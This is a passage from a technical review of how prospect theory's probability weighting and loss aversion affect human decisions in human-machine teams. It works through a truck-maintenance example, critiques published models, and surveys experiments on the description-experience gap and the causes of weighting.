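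### Which hypothesis is number 0?

The Prelec function is also a problematic model of belief, because a person's beliefs in two competing hypotheses should add up to 1, but w(p) and w(1 − p) usually don't. The model applies the function to the probability of hypothesis 0 and assigns the remainder to hypothesis 1, so the result depends on the arbitrary choice of which hypothesis is labeled 0.

Suppose α is 0.65, β is 1 and one hypothesis has a prior of 0.3. If it is labelled hypothesis 0, the person's belief in it is 0.32. If it is labelled hypothesis 1, the person weights the other hypothesis's prior of 0.7 as 0.60, which leaves a belief of 0.40 in this one. In the truck example, the manager acts as if one truck in fifteen were faulty when "sound" is hypothesis 0, and as if one in twelve were faulty when the labels are swapped.

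When the person comes last, the noise is 1 and the machine has the true prior, the risk at 0.3 is 0.2214 with accurate beliefs. Distorted beliefs raise it by 0.0002 to 0.2216 under one label, and by about ten times as much, to 0.2235, under the other.

Cumulative prospect theory avoids this problem by ranking outcomes, but hypotheses have no such ranking. A sound truck and a faulty one can each lead to a cost, depending on what the manager decides.

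If the curve crosses the diagonal at ½, the difference almost disappears, and the typical person's belief is 0.37 under one label and 0.36 under the other. *Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population* (2017) uses a version of the Prelec function with logarithms to base 2, which always crosses at ½ and is identical to the curve that Seo and colleagues fit when costs are equal. The paper justifies this crossing point by the intuition that most people perceive 50-50 odds correctly. L'Haridon and Vieider's estimates nearly agree, giving a probability of ½ a weight of 0.48, but Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains gives it 0.42.

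The assumption is much harder to defend when costs are unequal. Seo and colleagues then move the point where the curve crosses the diagonal to the balance point, which is 0.98 for the trucks. Measured curves cross somewhere between a third and a half, and a person's curve would also have to change with the cost of a breakdown.

A designer who wants to keep the belief interpretation has better options. One is to weight both hypotheses and rescale the results to add up to 1, which turns the prior of 0.3 into 0.35 however the hypotheses are labelled. Another is the log-odds rule from the work on base-rate neglect, which treats the two hypotheses alike if no constant is added. About a quarter of the estimates that Imai and colleagues collected use a log-odds weighting function with an extra parameter for height.

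## What changes when loss aversion and the rest of the theory are added?

Seo and colleagues' model leaves out the reference point, loss aversion and the curved value function. Other engineers have added these parts of prospect theory to models of the same choice between two hypotheses, usually starting with one person instead of a team. Their results depend heavily on whether the person counts a caught fault as a gain and on whether the model ranks outcomes before weighting them.

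### When does loss aversion cancel out?

Take a manager who has seen the evidence and knows the correct probability that the truck is faulty. Calling it in is the better choice when

P(fault) / P(sound) > [v(sound truck left alone) − v(false alarm)] / [v(fault caught) − v(miss)]

The right-hand side is the manager's cost ratio. Multiplying it by p₀/(1 − p₀) gives the threshold of the likelihood ratio test.

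If both errors are losses and correct decisions count as zero, loss aversion multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio by the same factor, which cancels. A manager who feels losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains then makes the same decisions as one who doesn't. Seo and colleagues count outcomes this way, so loss aversion alone would not change their results.

Loss aversion does matter if catching a fault counts as a gain. Suppose a catch is worth +1, either error is worth −1, and leaving a sound truck alone is worth 0. The cost ratio is then 0.5 without loss aversion and 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, with a loss-aversion factor of 2.25. The manager now needs a 41% chance of a fault before acting, instead of 33%, and so intervenes less. The threshold rises because loss aversion magnifies the whole difference between calling in a sound truck and leaving it alone, but only half of the difference between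 catching a fault and missing it, since the other half is a gain.

If half the trucks are faulty and the manager's noise is 1, this shift reduces false alarms from 58% to 45% of sound trucks and raises misses from 12% to 19% of faulty ones. The average payoff, calculated without loss aversion, falls from 0.095 to 0.084 per truck. Even extreme loss aversion can't raise the cost ratio above 1 with these stakes, so the manager will always act when a fault is more likely than not.

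With other stakes, loss aversion can make a person intervene more. Geng, Brahma and colleagues (2020), in *Prospect Theoretic Utility Based Human Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that the threshold moves in only one direction as loss aversion grows. The direction depends on which of two products is larger. The first is the gain from a catch times the loss from a false alarm, and the second is the gain from rightly doing nothing times the loss from a miss. Loss aversion raises the threshold if the first product is larger and lowers it if the second is. In their main example, the gain from either correct decision is 20, the loss from a false alarm is 20 and the loss from a miss is 80. The products are 400 and 1,600, so a more loss-averse person raises the alarm more readily.

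### One truck, two reference points

Whether a catch is a gain depends on the reference point. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, note that this point may be the status quo, an expected outcome or a level that would satisfy the person, and that it can vary by person and context.

With Scania's costs, one manager might treat a breakdown as a loss of 500. Another might expect faulty trucks to break down and treat each prevented breakdown as a gain of 500. Both count an unnecessary check as a loss of 10. Without loss aversion, both have a cost ratio of 0.02. Adding loss aversion leaves the first manager's ratio unchanged and raises the second manager's to 0.045.

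Probability weighting then pushes in the other direction. Geng and colleagues assume that the person updates correctly on the evidence and distorts only the resulting probabilities. They use Tversky and Kahneman's curve, for which

w(p) / w(1 − p) = (p / (1 − p))^γ

The person's decision rule is therefore still a likelihood ratio test, with the threshold

(cost ratio)^(1/γ) × p₀/(1 − p₀)

If the cost ratio is below 1, as it is for the trucks, a γ below 1 lowers the threshold, so the person intervenes more. Each option in this model leads to at most one gain and one loss, so ranking the outcomes would not change the result. The rule is consistent with the cumulative theory, except that it uses one curve for both gains and losses.

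The next table shows the rule applied to a manager who decides alone, with noise of 1 and a loss aversion factor of 2.25. Where probabilities are weighted, γ is 0.69. "Curved values" means that the 1992 exponent of 0.88 is also applied. The costs are Bayes risks at Scania's actual prices.

| How the manager counts outcomes | Threshold, true probabilities | Cost per truck | Threshold, weighted probabilities | Cost per truck |
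|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns as losses | 1.18 | 5.56 | 0.20 | 8.63 |
| Breakdowns as losses, curved values | 1.89 | 5.88 | 0.40 | 7.15 |
| Prevented breakdowns as gains | 2.66 | 6.38 | 0.66 | 6.09 |
| Prevented breakdowns as gains, curved values | 4.25 | 7.15 | 1.30 | 5.58 |

A manager with all three features of the theory who sees prevented breakdowns as gains has a cost of 5.58, close to the lowest possible cost of 5.56. Probability weighting makes this manager too ready to intervene, while loss aversion and curved values make them too reluctant, and the two tendencies nearly cancel. Correcting only the probability weighting would leave the manager too reluctant and raise the cost to 7.15. If the manager kept all three features but saw breakdowns as losses, they would be too ready to intervene, and the cost would also be 7.15.

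The match is this close partly by luck, because these managers act at fault probabilities of a few per cent or less, where the weighting formulas are unreliable. With a Prelec curve (α = 0.65, β = 1) in place of Tversky and Kahneman's, the threshold in the bottom row would be about 0.62 instead of 1.30, and the cost about 6.2.

### Choosing a rule before the evidence arrives

A manager might instead write a standing rule for which trucks to call in, before seeing any of them. Under expected utility theory, the best standing rule leads to the same decisions as making the best choice for each truck, but with distorted probabilities the two can differ.

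Nadendla, Brahma and Varshney (2016), in *Towards the Design of Prospect-Theory based Human Decision Rules for Hypothesis Testing*, study a person who chooses a standing rule. There are four possible combinations of decision and truth. The person weights the probability of each combination, multiplies it by the perceived cost, and adds up the results. If F is the rule's false alarm rate and M its miss rate, this behavioural risk is

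w(p₀(1 − F)) · v(c₀₀) + w(p₀F) · v(c₁₀) + w((1 − p₀)M) · v(c₀₁) + w((1 − p₀)(1 − M)) · v(c₁₁)

Here c₀₀ and c₁₁ are the costs of the two correct decisions. Because v applies to costs, a positive value is a perceived loss and a negative value is a perceived gain. If the probabilities and costs are undistorted, the formula gives the ordinary Bayes risk.

Nadendla and colleagues simplify the weighting function to two extreme types, an "optimist" who overweights every probability (w is concave throughout) and a "pessimist" who underweights every probability (w is convex throughout). These labels suit gains but are odd for losses, where the optimist exaggerates the chance of something bad. *Detection in Human-sensor Systems under Quantum Prospect Theory using Bayesian Persuasion Frameworks* (Hu and Zhu, 2023) uses the same family of curves with the labels swapped.

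The four theorems of Nadendla and colleagues give the following results:

| | All four outcomes feel like losses | All four outcomes feel like gains |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Ignores the evidence | Uses the evidence |
| Pessimist | Uses the evidence | Ignores the evidence |

Those who ignore the evidence make the same decision every time. When the two errors cost the same and so do the two correct decisions, they always choose the likelier hypothesis. (The printed rule has this backwards, but the derivation and the worked example both support the likelier one.)

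An optimist can prefer to ignore free evidence, because each kind of error is weighted separately. Suppose the hypotheses are equally likely, each error costs 1, correct decisions cost nothing, noise is 1 and w(p) = √p. A sensible test is wrong 31% of the time, half from false alarms and half from misses. Each kind of error has a probability of 0.154 and a weight of 0.39, so the perceived risk is 0.79. Always choosing the same hypothesis is wrong 50% of the time, but all the errors are of one kind, so the perceived risk is 0.71. The optimist therefore prefers always choosing the same hypothesis, even though it is wrong more often.

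This happens only if the distortion is strong. The published theorem covers every optimist who sees all outcomes as losses, but its proof does not account for the fact that misses add less to the perceived risk as the person catches more faults. With w(p) = p^0.9 in the same example, the perceived risk is 0.372 if the person uses the evidence and 0.536 if they ignore it. Ignoring it gives the lower perceived risk only when the exponent is below about 0.59.

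The result also depends on weighting each outcome separately, as the 1979 version of the theory does. Cumulative prospect theory treats two equally bad errors as a single outcome with one total probability. Since w always increases with probability, a lower chance of error is always better, and the optimist uses the evidence just as someone who doesn't distort probabilities would. Vaidanis and Kountouris call cumulative weighting a critical modification because it prevents such violations of stochastic dominance.

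Nadendla and colleagues acknowledge that real people are neither optimists nor pessimists as they define those terms. Geng and colleagues question whether people use a standing rule, citing psychological research to argue that people decide after seeing the evidence. In their computations, when probability weighting and loss aversion are strong, someone who picks a standing rule strays further from the rational cut-off than someone who decides case by case.

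### Is a likelihood ratio test still the best rule?

Every agent in the team models uses a likelihood ratio test. Gezici and Varshney (2018), in *On the Optimality of Likelihood Ratio Test for Prospect Theory*, asked whether someone who minimises behavioural risk would also use one, for any increasing weighting function.

They prove that a likelihood ratio test is optimal if, under at least one hypothesis, the error and the correct decision have opposite signs. Suppose a false alarm feels like a loss and leaving a sound truck alone feels like a gain. Any rule can be replaced with the likelihood ratio test that catches the same share of faults. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule with that catch rate has fewer false alarms. The switch therefore makes the loss less likely and the gain more likely, and changes nothing for faulty trucks. Both effects lower the behavioural risk, so the original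 rule can't have been better.

The argument also holds if correct decisions count as zero, as in the team models, because then only the loss changes. It fails when an error and the correct decision both feel like losses. Fewer false alarms then make the smaller loss more frequent, and the extra weight on that loss can outweigh the benefit.

In such cases, the person may do best by choosing at random between rules, but they never need more than two. For a given false alarm rate, a likelihood ratio test catches the most faults, and a reversed test, which chooses hypothesis 1 when the evidence is against it, catches the fewest. Any other rule's catch rate lies between these two, so switching between the tests at random can match it.

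Gezici and Varshney give an example in which mixing two tests helps. The two hypotheses are equally likely, and the reading has a mean of 0 under hypothesis 0 and 1.5 under hypothesis 1, with noise of 1. The perceived costs are 0.5 and 0.8 for correctly choosing hypotheses 0 and 1, 1.2 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss. The best single test has a behavioural risk of 0.2864, and the best mixture lowers it to 0.2545. In that mixture, the person chooses hypothesis 1 if the reading is above 0.45 with a probability of 0.627. With the remaining probability of 0.373, they use the reversed test and choose hypothesis 1 only if the reading is below −0.45, even though a low reading favours hypothesis 0.

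The weighting parameter in this example is 2, far from the 0.61 and 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated. At 2, a 50% chance has a weight of 0.35 and a 25% chance has a weight of 0.08. Four outcomes with a 25% chance each therefore have a total weight of 0.32, compared with 0.71 for two outcomes with a 50% chance each. The mixture lowers the perceived risk by spreading probability over more outcomes. With a parameter of 0.69, the person in this example would ignore the evidence and always choose hypothesis 0.

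### Perceived risk and true risk

A rule that lowers a person's perceived risk can raise the cost to everyone else. The next table recalculates the example twice more, first applying the same curve to ranked outcomes, then using true probabilities and the perceived costs without adjustment.

| Rule | Behavioural risk | Risk with ranked outcomes | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single test for the person | 0.286 | 0.649 | 0.730 |
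| Best mixture for the person | 0.255 | 0.726 | 0.810 |
| Always choose hypothesis 0 | 0.530 | 0.677 | 0.750 |
| Best test with true probabilities | 0.304 | 0.641 | 0.723 |

The person judges the mixture to be the best of the four rules, but it has the highest true cost of the four, and the person would do better to ignore the evidence completely. A machine built to minimise this person's behavioural risk would raise the average cost to 12% above the lowest possible.

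Ranking the outcomes puts the four rules in the same order as their true costs. More generally, it rules out reading the evidence backwards, as long as an error costs more than the correct decision. This is because the ordinary test has the fewest misses for any false alarm rate, and turning a miss into a catch replaces a worse outcome with a better one, which the cumulative theory always counts as an improvement.

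Gezici and Varshney's other example uses a more human-like parameter of 0.7. A noisy channel transmits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the receiver must decide which one was sent. Three of the four outcomes feel like gains. The best rule for the person is a randomised likelihood ratio test that always chooses 0 when a 0 arrives, but chooses 1 only 36% of the time when a 1 arrives. Compared with always trusting the channel, this rule again raises the perceived gain, from 1.504 to 1.542, while slightly lowering the true average gain, from 1.623 to 1.608.

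Ranking outcomes doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In the channel example, with the same curve for gains and losses, the person would always choose 0 and ignore what arrives, for a true gain of 1.600. Randomising can also still be necessary. Brihaye and colleagues show that the best plan for a sequence of risky choices can require it under the full cumulative theory.

Perceived and true risk are harder to separate for loss aversion than for a distorted prior. A wrong belief about the fault rate is a mistake, but a patient who dreads one outcome more than another may have different priorities from the hospital. For the trucks, the company bears the costs, so it is reasonable to judge the manager by them.

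### What happens in a team?

Geng and colleagues simulate several kinds of team in which the people follow the paper's decision rule, and they judge each team by its undistorted expected utility. The true prior is 0.7, the payoffs are those given above, and the reading has a mean of 0 or 5 and a variance of 2.25.

The person who makes the best decisions alone is again not the best adviser for a team with a rational machine. Geng and colleagues report an ideal cut-off of 2.28 for a person working alone and 2.41 for an adviser. Unlike the final decider in Seo and colleagues' model, this machine has the adviser's actual error rates, so the result doesn't depend on a wrong estimate of them. But the effect may be smaller than reported, because the formulas give cut-offs of about 2.47 and 2.49 with the printed payoffs.

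When the machine advises and the person decides, the best cut-off for the machine depends on the person's biases. Geng and colleagues also report that a person with a loss aversion factor of 2 made better decisions than one with a factor of 1.5, because loss aversion offset the effects of probability weighting. Their threshold formula doesn't support this for the printed payoffs. With a γ of 0.72, the threshold is 0.62 for a factor of 2 and 0.68 for a factor of 1.5. The rational threshold is 0.93, so the more loss-averse person is further off. Whether biases offset each other depends on the payoffs, though they do for the manager who sees prevented breakdowns as gains. Geng and colleagues' broader advice, to judge a person by all their parameters together, still holds.

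People are also inconsistent. Geng and colleagues model this by letting a person's cut-off vary randomly between decisions, following a normal distribution. The variance of the cut-off adds to the variance of the evidence, so an inconsistent person performs like a consistent one with noisier evidence. Inconsistency always hurts people whose average cut-off is reasonable (from just below 0 to just above 5 in the example). Some inconsistency helps people with more extreme cut-offs, because it occasionally moves them towards a sensible decision.

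Inconsistency also changes which adviser is best. As the variance of the adviser's cut-off rises from 0 to 1, then to 4, the best average cut-off falls from 2.41 to 2.2, then to 1.98. A designer would therefore need to know how much a person varies as well as how biased they are on average. A later overview, *Human-Machine Collaboration for Smart Decision Making* (Geng and Varshney, 2023), still lists the effects of time pressure, limited memory and emotion on human decisions among the open problems.

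In larger groups, each person votes separately and a machine combines the votes. Geng and colleagues find that with a simple majority rule, the team's expected utility stops improving at about ten people, mostly because the task is easy. By their formulas, a typical voter raises a false alarm about 7% of the time and misses about 5% of the time, so a majority vote of ten people is almost never wrong. On a harder task, expected utility would keep improving beyond ten people.

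A machine that knows each voter's error rates can do better than a majority rule. It adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the votes, so an alarm counts for more when it comes from someone who rarely raises false ones. If the machine knows only the group's average error rates, it can still choose how many votes to require before deciding on hypothesis 1. That number need not be half the votes, because it depends on the prior, the payoffs and how readily a loss-averse group raises the alarm.

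## Is probability weighting stable enough to design around?

The models described so far assign each person one fixed weighting curve. If the curve changes with the screen or with the person's experience, a machine tuned to it will no longer fit that person. The evidence suggests that curves do change, and that they depend heavily on whether people were told a probability or learned it by watching outcomes.

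### Told the odds, or learning them from outcomes

In most of the experiments behind the measured curves, researchers tell participants the exact probabilities. In another kind of experiment, participants start out knowing nothing about the options. They sample each option as often as they like, see what it pays each time, and then make one choice that counts. The difference between choices in the two kinds of experiment is called the description-experience gap.

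*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) illustrates the gap with results from 2004. The table shows how many people chose the gamble over the sure amount.

| Gamble | Sure amount | Told the odds | Learned from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
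| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

The last row is the most similar to the truck case. Most people who had been told about the rare large loss paid to avoid it, while most of those who had sampled outcomes instead took the risk.

Wulff and colleagues then pooled the raw data from 80 data sets, in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices from experience. They compared these with about 31,000 choices by 2,208 people who were told the odds. On average, people who learned from samples were 9.7 percentage points more likely to choose as if they underweighted the rare outcome. By another measure, the share of choices that cumulative prospect theory predicted correctly with its 1992 parameters was 13.4 percentage points lower for people who learned from samples.

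The gap averaged 20.2 points when one option was safe and about 7.5 when both were risky. With a safe option, it also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Calling in a truck is close to a safe option, since it costs little and the manager knows the price in advance. The gap therefore tends to be large in problems like the workshop's.

Small samples explain much of this. The median participant drew 20 samples, and in 36% of trials at least one possible outcome never appeared in the participant's sample. If one truck in sixty is faulty, a manager who sees 20 trucks has a 71% chance of seeing no faulty ones.

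But the gap remains when people have better samples. It still averaged 14.8 points across experiments that tried to reduce or remove sampling error. Wulff and colleagues also looked at trials in which people happened to see outcomes at close to their true rates. They had enough data to do this for six choice problems, and the gap remained in five.

Klingebiel and Zhu attribute part of the gap to the doubt a sample leaves about which option is better on average, since stated probabilities are exact. In their two laboratory studies and a review of earlier work, people who chose from samples responded strongly to how much doubt remained.

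It is less clear whether people who learn from experience have a different weighting curve. A person can underweight a rare event relative to its true probability because they saw it less often than that probability implies. Analyses that fit curves to the frequencies people actually saw disagree. Wulff and colleagues count 14 that found overweighting of rare events and 12 that found underweighting. Their own exploratory fit gives a nearly straight line when one option is safe and the usual inverse-S curve when both are risky.

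### After a thousand successes

Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 decisions, and many overseers each watch 1,000 of them. About 37% will see no failure, 37% will see exactly one, and 26% will see more. After 500 decisions, 61% will have seen none, and everyone else will have seen a failure rate at least twice the true one. The overseers' estimates at that point may be right on average, but most will be too low.

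Wulff and colleagues describe a simple alternative to probability weighting, in which people judge by the average of the outcomes they have seen and don't need to think about probabilities. An overseer who does this will treat a machine with a perfect record as a perfect machine, but a thousand successes without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

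Whether that matters depends on the costs. At Scania's costs, a check is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above about 2%, so an overseer with this record is right to leave the machine alone. If a failure cost 1,000 times as much as a check, the threshold would be about 0.1%. The same record could then come from a machine that needs checking every time.

Wulff and colleagues found that recent outcomes counted for more than older ones only when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling. When the experimenter set the number of samples, early and late outcomes had about the same influence. An overseer who sees whatever arrives during a shift is more like the second group, so a recent failure may not count for more than an old one, although these experiments lasted minutes rather than the months of a shift pattern.

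Many overseers also have both kinds of information, such as an error rate in the manual and their own memory of the machine. In one experiment in the review, people who received a list of all possible outcomes after sampling still overweighted rare events, but less than people who were told the odds.

### The same facts, shown at once or one by one

In *A Cognitive Foundation for Perceiving Uncertainty*, Bohren, Hascher and colleagues (2024) gave everyone the same complete information, which removed sampling error. Participants chose between two assets with 11 equally likely states. One asset paid 20 cents more than the other in ten states and $2 less in the eleventh. Both had the same set of payoffs, from $0 to $2, so prospect theory, which evaluates each asset separately, predicts no preference between them.

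When people saw all the states at once, 42% chose the asset that usually did better, compared with 85% when they saw the states one at a time. Bohren and colleagues attribute the difference to attention and memory. The one extreme state stands out on a full display, but people who see the states in sequence may forget it or confuse it with another.

They tested the explanation by changing each factor separately. Making the extreme state less conspicuous on the full display raised the share of people choosing the usually better asset from 42% to 66%. In the sequence, where that share had been 85%, letting people keep a written record lowered it by more than 20 points, and so did shortening the sequence. Together, these changes closed the gap between the two formats. Adding a third asset that people could easily confuse with the usually worse one reversed the gap, and only 32% then chose the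 usually better asset.

People's stated beliefs about the assets shifted along with their choices. This gives some support to Seo and colleagues' use of the weighting curve as a distortion of belief, but it also suggests that the distortion depends on the display. An overseer may worry too much when a year of results appears on one page with the single failure in red, and too little when the same results arrive one by one.

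### When the better order reverses

A change of curve could matter to the team. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues list, younger adults who learned from samples had a Prelec α of 1.3 for gains and 1.35 for losses, with β at 1. These values are close to the α of 1.38 that Seo and colleagues need for a final decider, which few people have when they are told the odds. Older adults' curves were almost straight, at 1.03 and 1.05.

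The next table compares such a person (α = 1.3) with the typical person from the earlier team calculations (α = 0.65). It again treats the weight as a belief, with a noise of 1 for both agents and equal costs. The machine has the true prior and assumes that the person shares it.

| Person | Belief for a prior of 0.1 | Risk at 0.1, person last | Risk at 0.1, person first | Risk at 0.3, person last | Risk at 0.3, person first |
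|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the odds, α = 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.1037 | 0.0971 | 0.2225 | 0.2196 |
| Learned from samples, α = 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.0973 | 0.0982 | 0.2215 | 0.2231 |

As before, the person who was told the odds should advise and the person who learned from samples should decide last. The differences are small, especially for the second person, but the better order reverses at both priors. A designer who measures an overseer's curve with stated lotteries and then assigns that person a stream of real cases could choose the wrong order.

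### Why do people weight probabilities at all?

Researchers disagree about why probability weighting occurs, and the main explanations make different predictions, which makes it harder for a designer to predict such changes. The patterns themselves are not in much doubt. According to Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioural research, dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated them.

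| Explanation | With a clearer display, more time or training | With the same numbers but no risk |
|---|---|---|
| A preference about risk | No change, if the person already understood the odds | No weighting |
| Uncertainty about the best choice | Less weighting, if the choice becomes easier | Weighting, if the choice is still hard |
| Complexity | Less weighting, if the person no longer needs a shortcut | About as much weighting |
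| A correction for the value curve | Less weighting could make choices worse | No weighting |

Bohren and colleagues found that the display changed both beliefs and choices while the facts stayed the same. This result is hard to explain if probability weighting is a preference about known risks rather than a mistake.

### Do the weights depend on rank?

The preference explanation also depends on whether people weight outcomes by rank, as the cumulative theory requires. For example, a lottery might offer one prize with a 40% chance and two others with a 30% chance each. On the 1992 curve for gains, a 30% prize has a weight of 0.32 if it is the best of the three, but only 0.16 if it ranks second to the 40% prize.

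The economists Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger tested this prediction in an experiment published in 2020. They raised one prize in a three-prize lottery and measured how large a cut in another prize people would accept. If weights depend on rank, that trade should change sharply when the raised prize moves from second place to first. They found almost no change. The usual parameters predict a change about ten times as large as any they observed. A separate test showed that the weighting curve wasn't a straight line, which would also have left the trade unchanged.

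Their results also count against the 1979 theory, because people didn't make the dominance errors it predicts. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike lotteries with many different outcomes. Mohammed Abdellaoui, Chen Li, Peter Wakker and George Wu replied that the original procedure had encouraged participants to use a shortcut instead of weighing the lotteries. With procedures meant to prevent this, they found support for rank dependence, but the question is still open.

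The team models of Seo and colleagues don't depend on whether probability weighting is stable, because they apply the weighting curve to a single prior. Stability matters more for the models of behavioural risk, where ranking rules out reading the evidence backwards.

### Uncertainty about the best choice

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber connect probability weighting to cognitive uncertainty, which they define in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026) as people's uncertainty about which decision is best for them, given their own preferences. They measure it by asking people, after each choice, how certain they are that it was their best one. Their main claim is that people who are less certain respond less to changes in the numbers.

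A simple version of the idea produces something close to the usual curve. Suppose an unsure person starts from 50% and moves only part of the way to the stated probability:

w(p) = (1 − u) · p + u · ½

where u measures their uncertainty. If u is 0.2, a 5% chance has a weight of 0.14 and a 95% chance has a weight of 0.86. A Prelec curve with an α of 0.65 gives 0.13 and 0.87. But here u belongs to the person and the task together, so the curve should become straighter as the task becomes easier or more familiar.

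In *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (2026), Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues question whether low confidence is a sign of poor decisions. Their experiments covered more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. People with low confidence showed less of the common ratio effect, in which someone prefers a sure prize to a larger risky one but switches when both chances shrink in proportion. In risky choices, low-confidence people also responded more strongly to changes in the numbers, the opposite of what Enke and Graeber's main claim predicts. In choices without risk they responded less, as predicted.

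The two teams also disagree about what people mean when they say they are unsure. In Bernheim and colleagues' survey, the leading reason for being unsure was that people couldn't know what they would receive. This suggests that many were reporting doubt about the outcome, not about their decision. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the answers that ranked this reason highest, people said the unknown outcome had made it hard to decide which option was best.

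That reply helps defend the measure, but it doesn't explain why unsure people responded more strongly in risky choices. Cognitive uncertainty may still account for part of the weighting curve, but a designer shouldn't assume that an overseer who reports low confidence has a flatter curve.

### Weighting without any risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked whether probability weighting depends on risk at all. Participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes, such as 10 boxes holding $25 each and 90 empty ones. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter paid the average of all 100 boxes, so this set paid $2.50 for certain.

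A mirror carries no risk to like or dislike, so valuing it at anything other than its average is a mistake. People overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued those with many, as they did with lotteries. In the main experiment, with 184 people, this pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly with lotteries also tended to show them more strongly with mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62.

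Oprea concludes that people use shortcuts when it takes effort to combine many pieces of information into one value. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Switching from a list of choices to another standard method of eliciting values changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. In a student sample with stakes five times as high, the weighting pattern was weaker both with and without risk.

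Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, argue that the participants were confused. Three quarters of them made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions, and some may have thought the mirrors were lotteries. Among the remaining quarter, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct or close to it, but valuations of lotteries still showed the usual pattern.

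Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that mistakes became much rarer as people worked through them. Even among the quarter of people who made no mistakes, the average valuation of the mirrors differed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of the valuation errors were in that direction.

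Both sides can be right about these data, because the median will be correct and the average wrong if at least half of the careful participants value a mirror correctly and most of the others err in the same direction. But the strong claim that lotteries and mirrors produce nearly the same behaviour doesn't hold up well for people who understand the task. Bernheim and colleagues tested it separately, using choices between lotteries and similar choices without risk. After they accounted for confusion, the common ratio effect and the avoidance of small risks remained robust in the risky choices but were much weaker in the riskless ones.

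Complexity therefore probably explains only part of the weighting in people who know exactly what they are choosing between. An overseer who sees an unexplained percentage on a screen may be more like the other three quarters of Oprea's participants. If so, explaining the percentage could change the overseer's weighting curve, and a machine tuned to the old curve would need adjusting.

### A correction for another distortion

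Herold and Netzer (2023), in *Second-best probability weighting*, suggest that probability weighting compensates for the curved value function. In their model, a person can accept or refuse a gamble with one possible gain, x, and one possible loss, y. Accepting at least breaks even on average when the odds of the gain are at least y/x. But a person with a curved value function undervalues large amounts relative to small ones, and in a gamble that is close to fair, the larger amount is the less likely one. Giving extra weight to small probabilities corrects for this.

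Under the 1992 value function, for example, a person without loss aversion values an amount x at x^0.88. If they also replace the odds q with q^0.88, the two distortions cancel exactly and they accept every gamble that has a positive average payoff. A 5% chance of winning $100 with a 95% chance of losing $5 is worth 25 cents on average. The person refuses this gamble if they use the curved values with the true probability, but accepts it if they treat the 5% as 7%. For most other value curves, no weighting function corrects every choice, but Herold and Netzer prove that the best one still overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones.

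The example also suggests that this explanation is incomplete. With an exponent of 0.88, it makes sense to treat 5% as 7%, but people's measured weight for a 5% chance of a gain is about 13%. To offset a loss aversion factor of 2.25, a person would also have to treat a 50% chance of a gain as 69%, but on the 1992 curves a 50% chance has almost the same weight for gains (0.42) as for losses (0.45).

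Herold and Netzer argue that correcting people's probabilities can make their choices worse if the value function stays the same, as happened to the workshop manager who saw prevented breakdowns as gains. This practical warning holds even if the evolutionary explanation is wrong.

### Is the curve suited to learning from others?

Seo and colleagues ask in a footnote whether people might be naturally close to optimal for social learning. If so, probability weighting would be a good response to two limits in their model: each agent serves only its own interest, and advisers can pass on only a yes or a no. They don't test this idea.

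Both ideas explain weighting as a remedy for some other imperfection, but they predict it under different conditions. On Herold and Netzer's account, weighting should appear wherever people use a curved value function, even when they choose alone. In the team model, an agent who decides alone does best with the true prior. Yet people in lottery experiments decide alone, with the odds stated, and most still weight probabilities.

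People may acquire the habit in groups and bring it to the laboratory, but no single habit would suit both roles in the model. With equal noise, the adviser should be open-minded and the final decider closed-minded. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* found open-minded beliefs in people who learn from others' choices, and these people are in the final decider's position. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the experiment didn't isolate the prior. A better test would measure the same people's priors in both roles to see whether the curve changes direction.

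## Do people who work with AI behave as the theory predicts?

Lottery and bead experiments show how people handle probabilities on their own. Far fewer experiments have tested prospect theory on people who get help from a machine, and the results are mixed. The way people use assistance resembles probability weighting, but a possible loss makes them trust AI more in some experiments and less in others. Several rival explanations predict the same mistakes.

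### Good and bad assistance

Using a phone keyboard's next-word suggestions is a small gamble, since a good suggestion saves time and a bad one wastes it. In *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions*, Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (2022) used probability weighting to predict that people would overuse such assistance when it is usually wrong and underuse it when it is usually right. Their reanalysis of data from an earlier study found both biases.

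The prediction depends on the stakes. Suppose a correct suggestion saves nine seconds and a wrong one wastes one, so that using it is worthwhile if it is right more than 10% of the time. A user who weights probabilities by a Prelec curve (α = 0.65, β = 1) and has no loss aversion would use it even if it were right only 3% of the time. If a correct suggestion instead saves one second and a wrong one wastes nine, the user should accept suggestions that are right more than 90% of the time, but would require 97%. When the stakes are equal, the break-even point stays at 50%.

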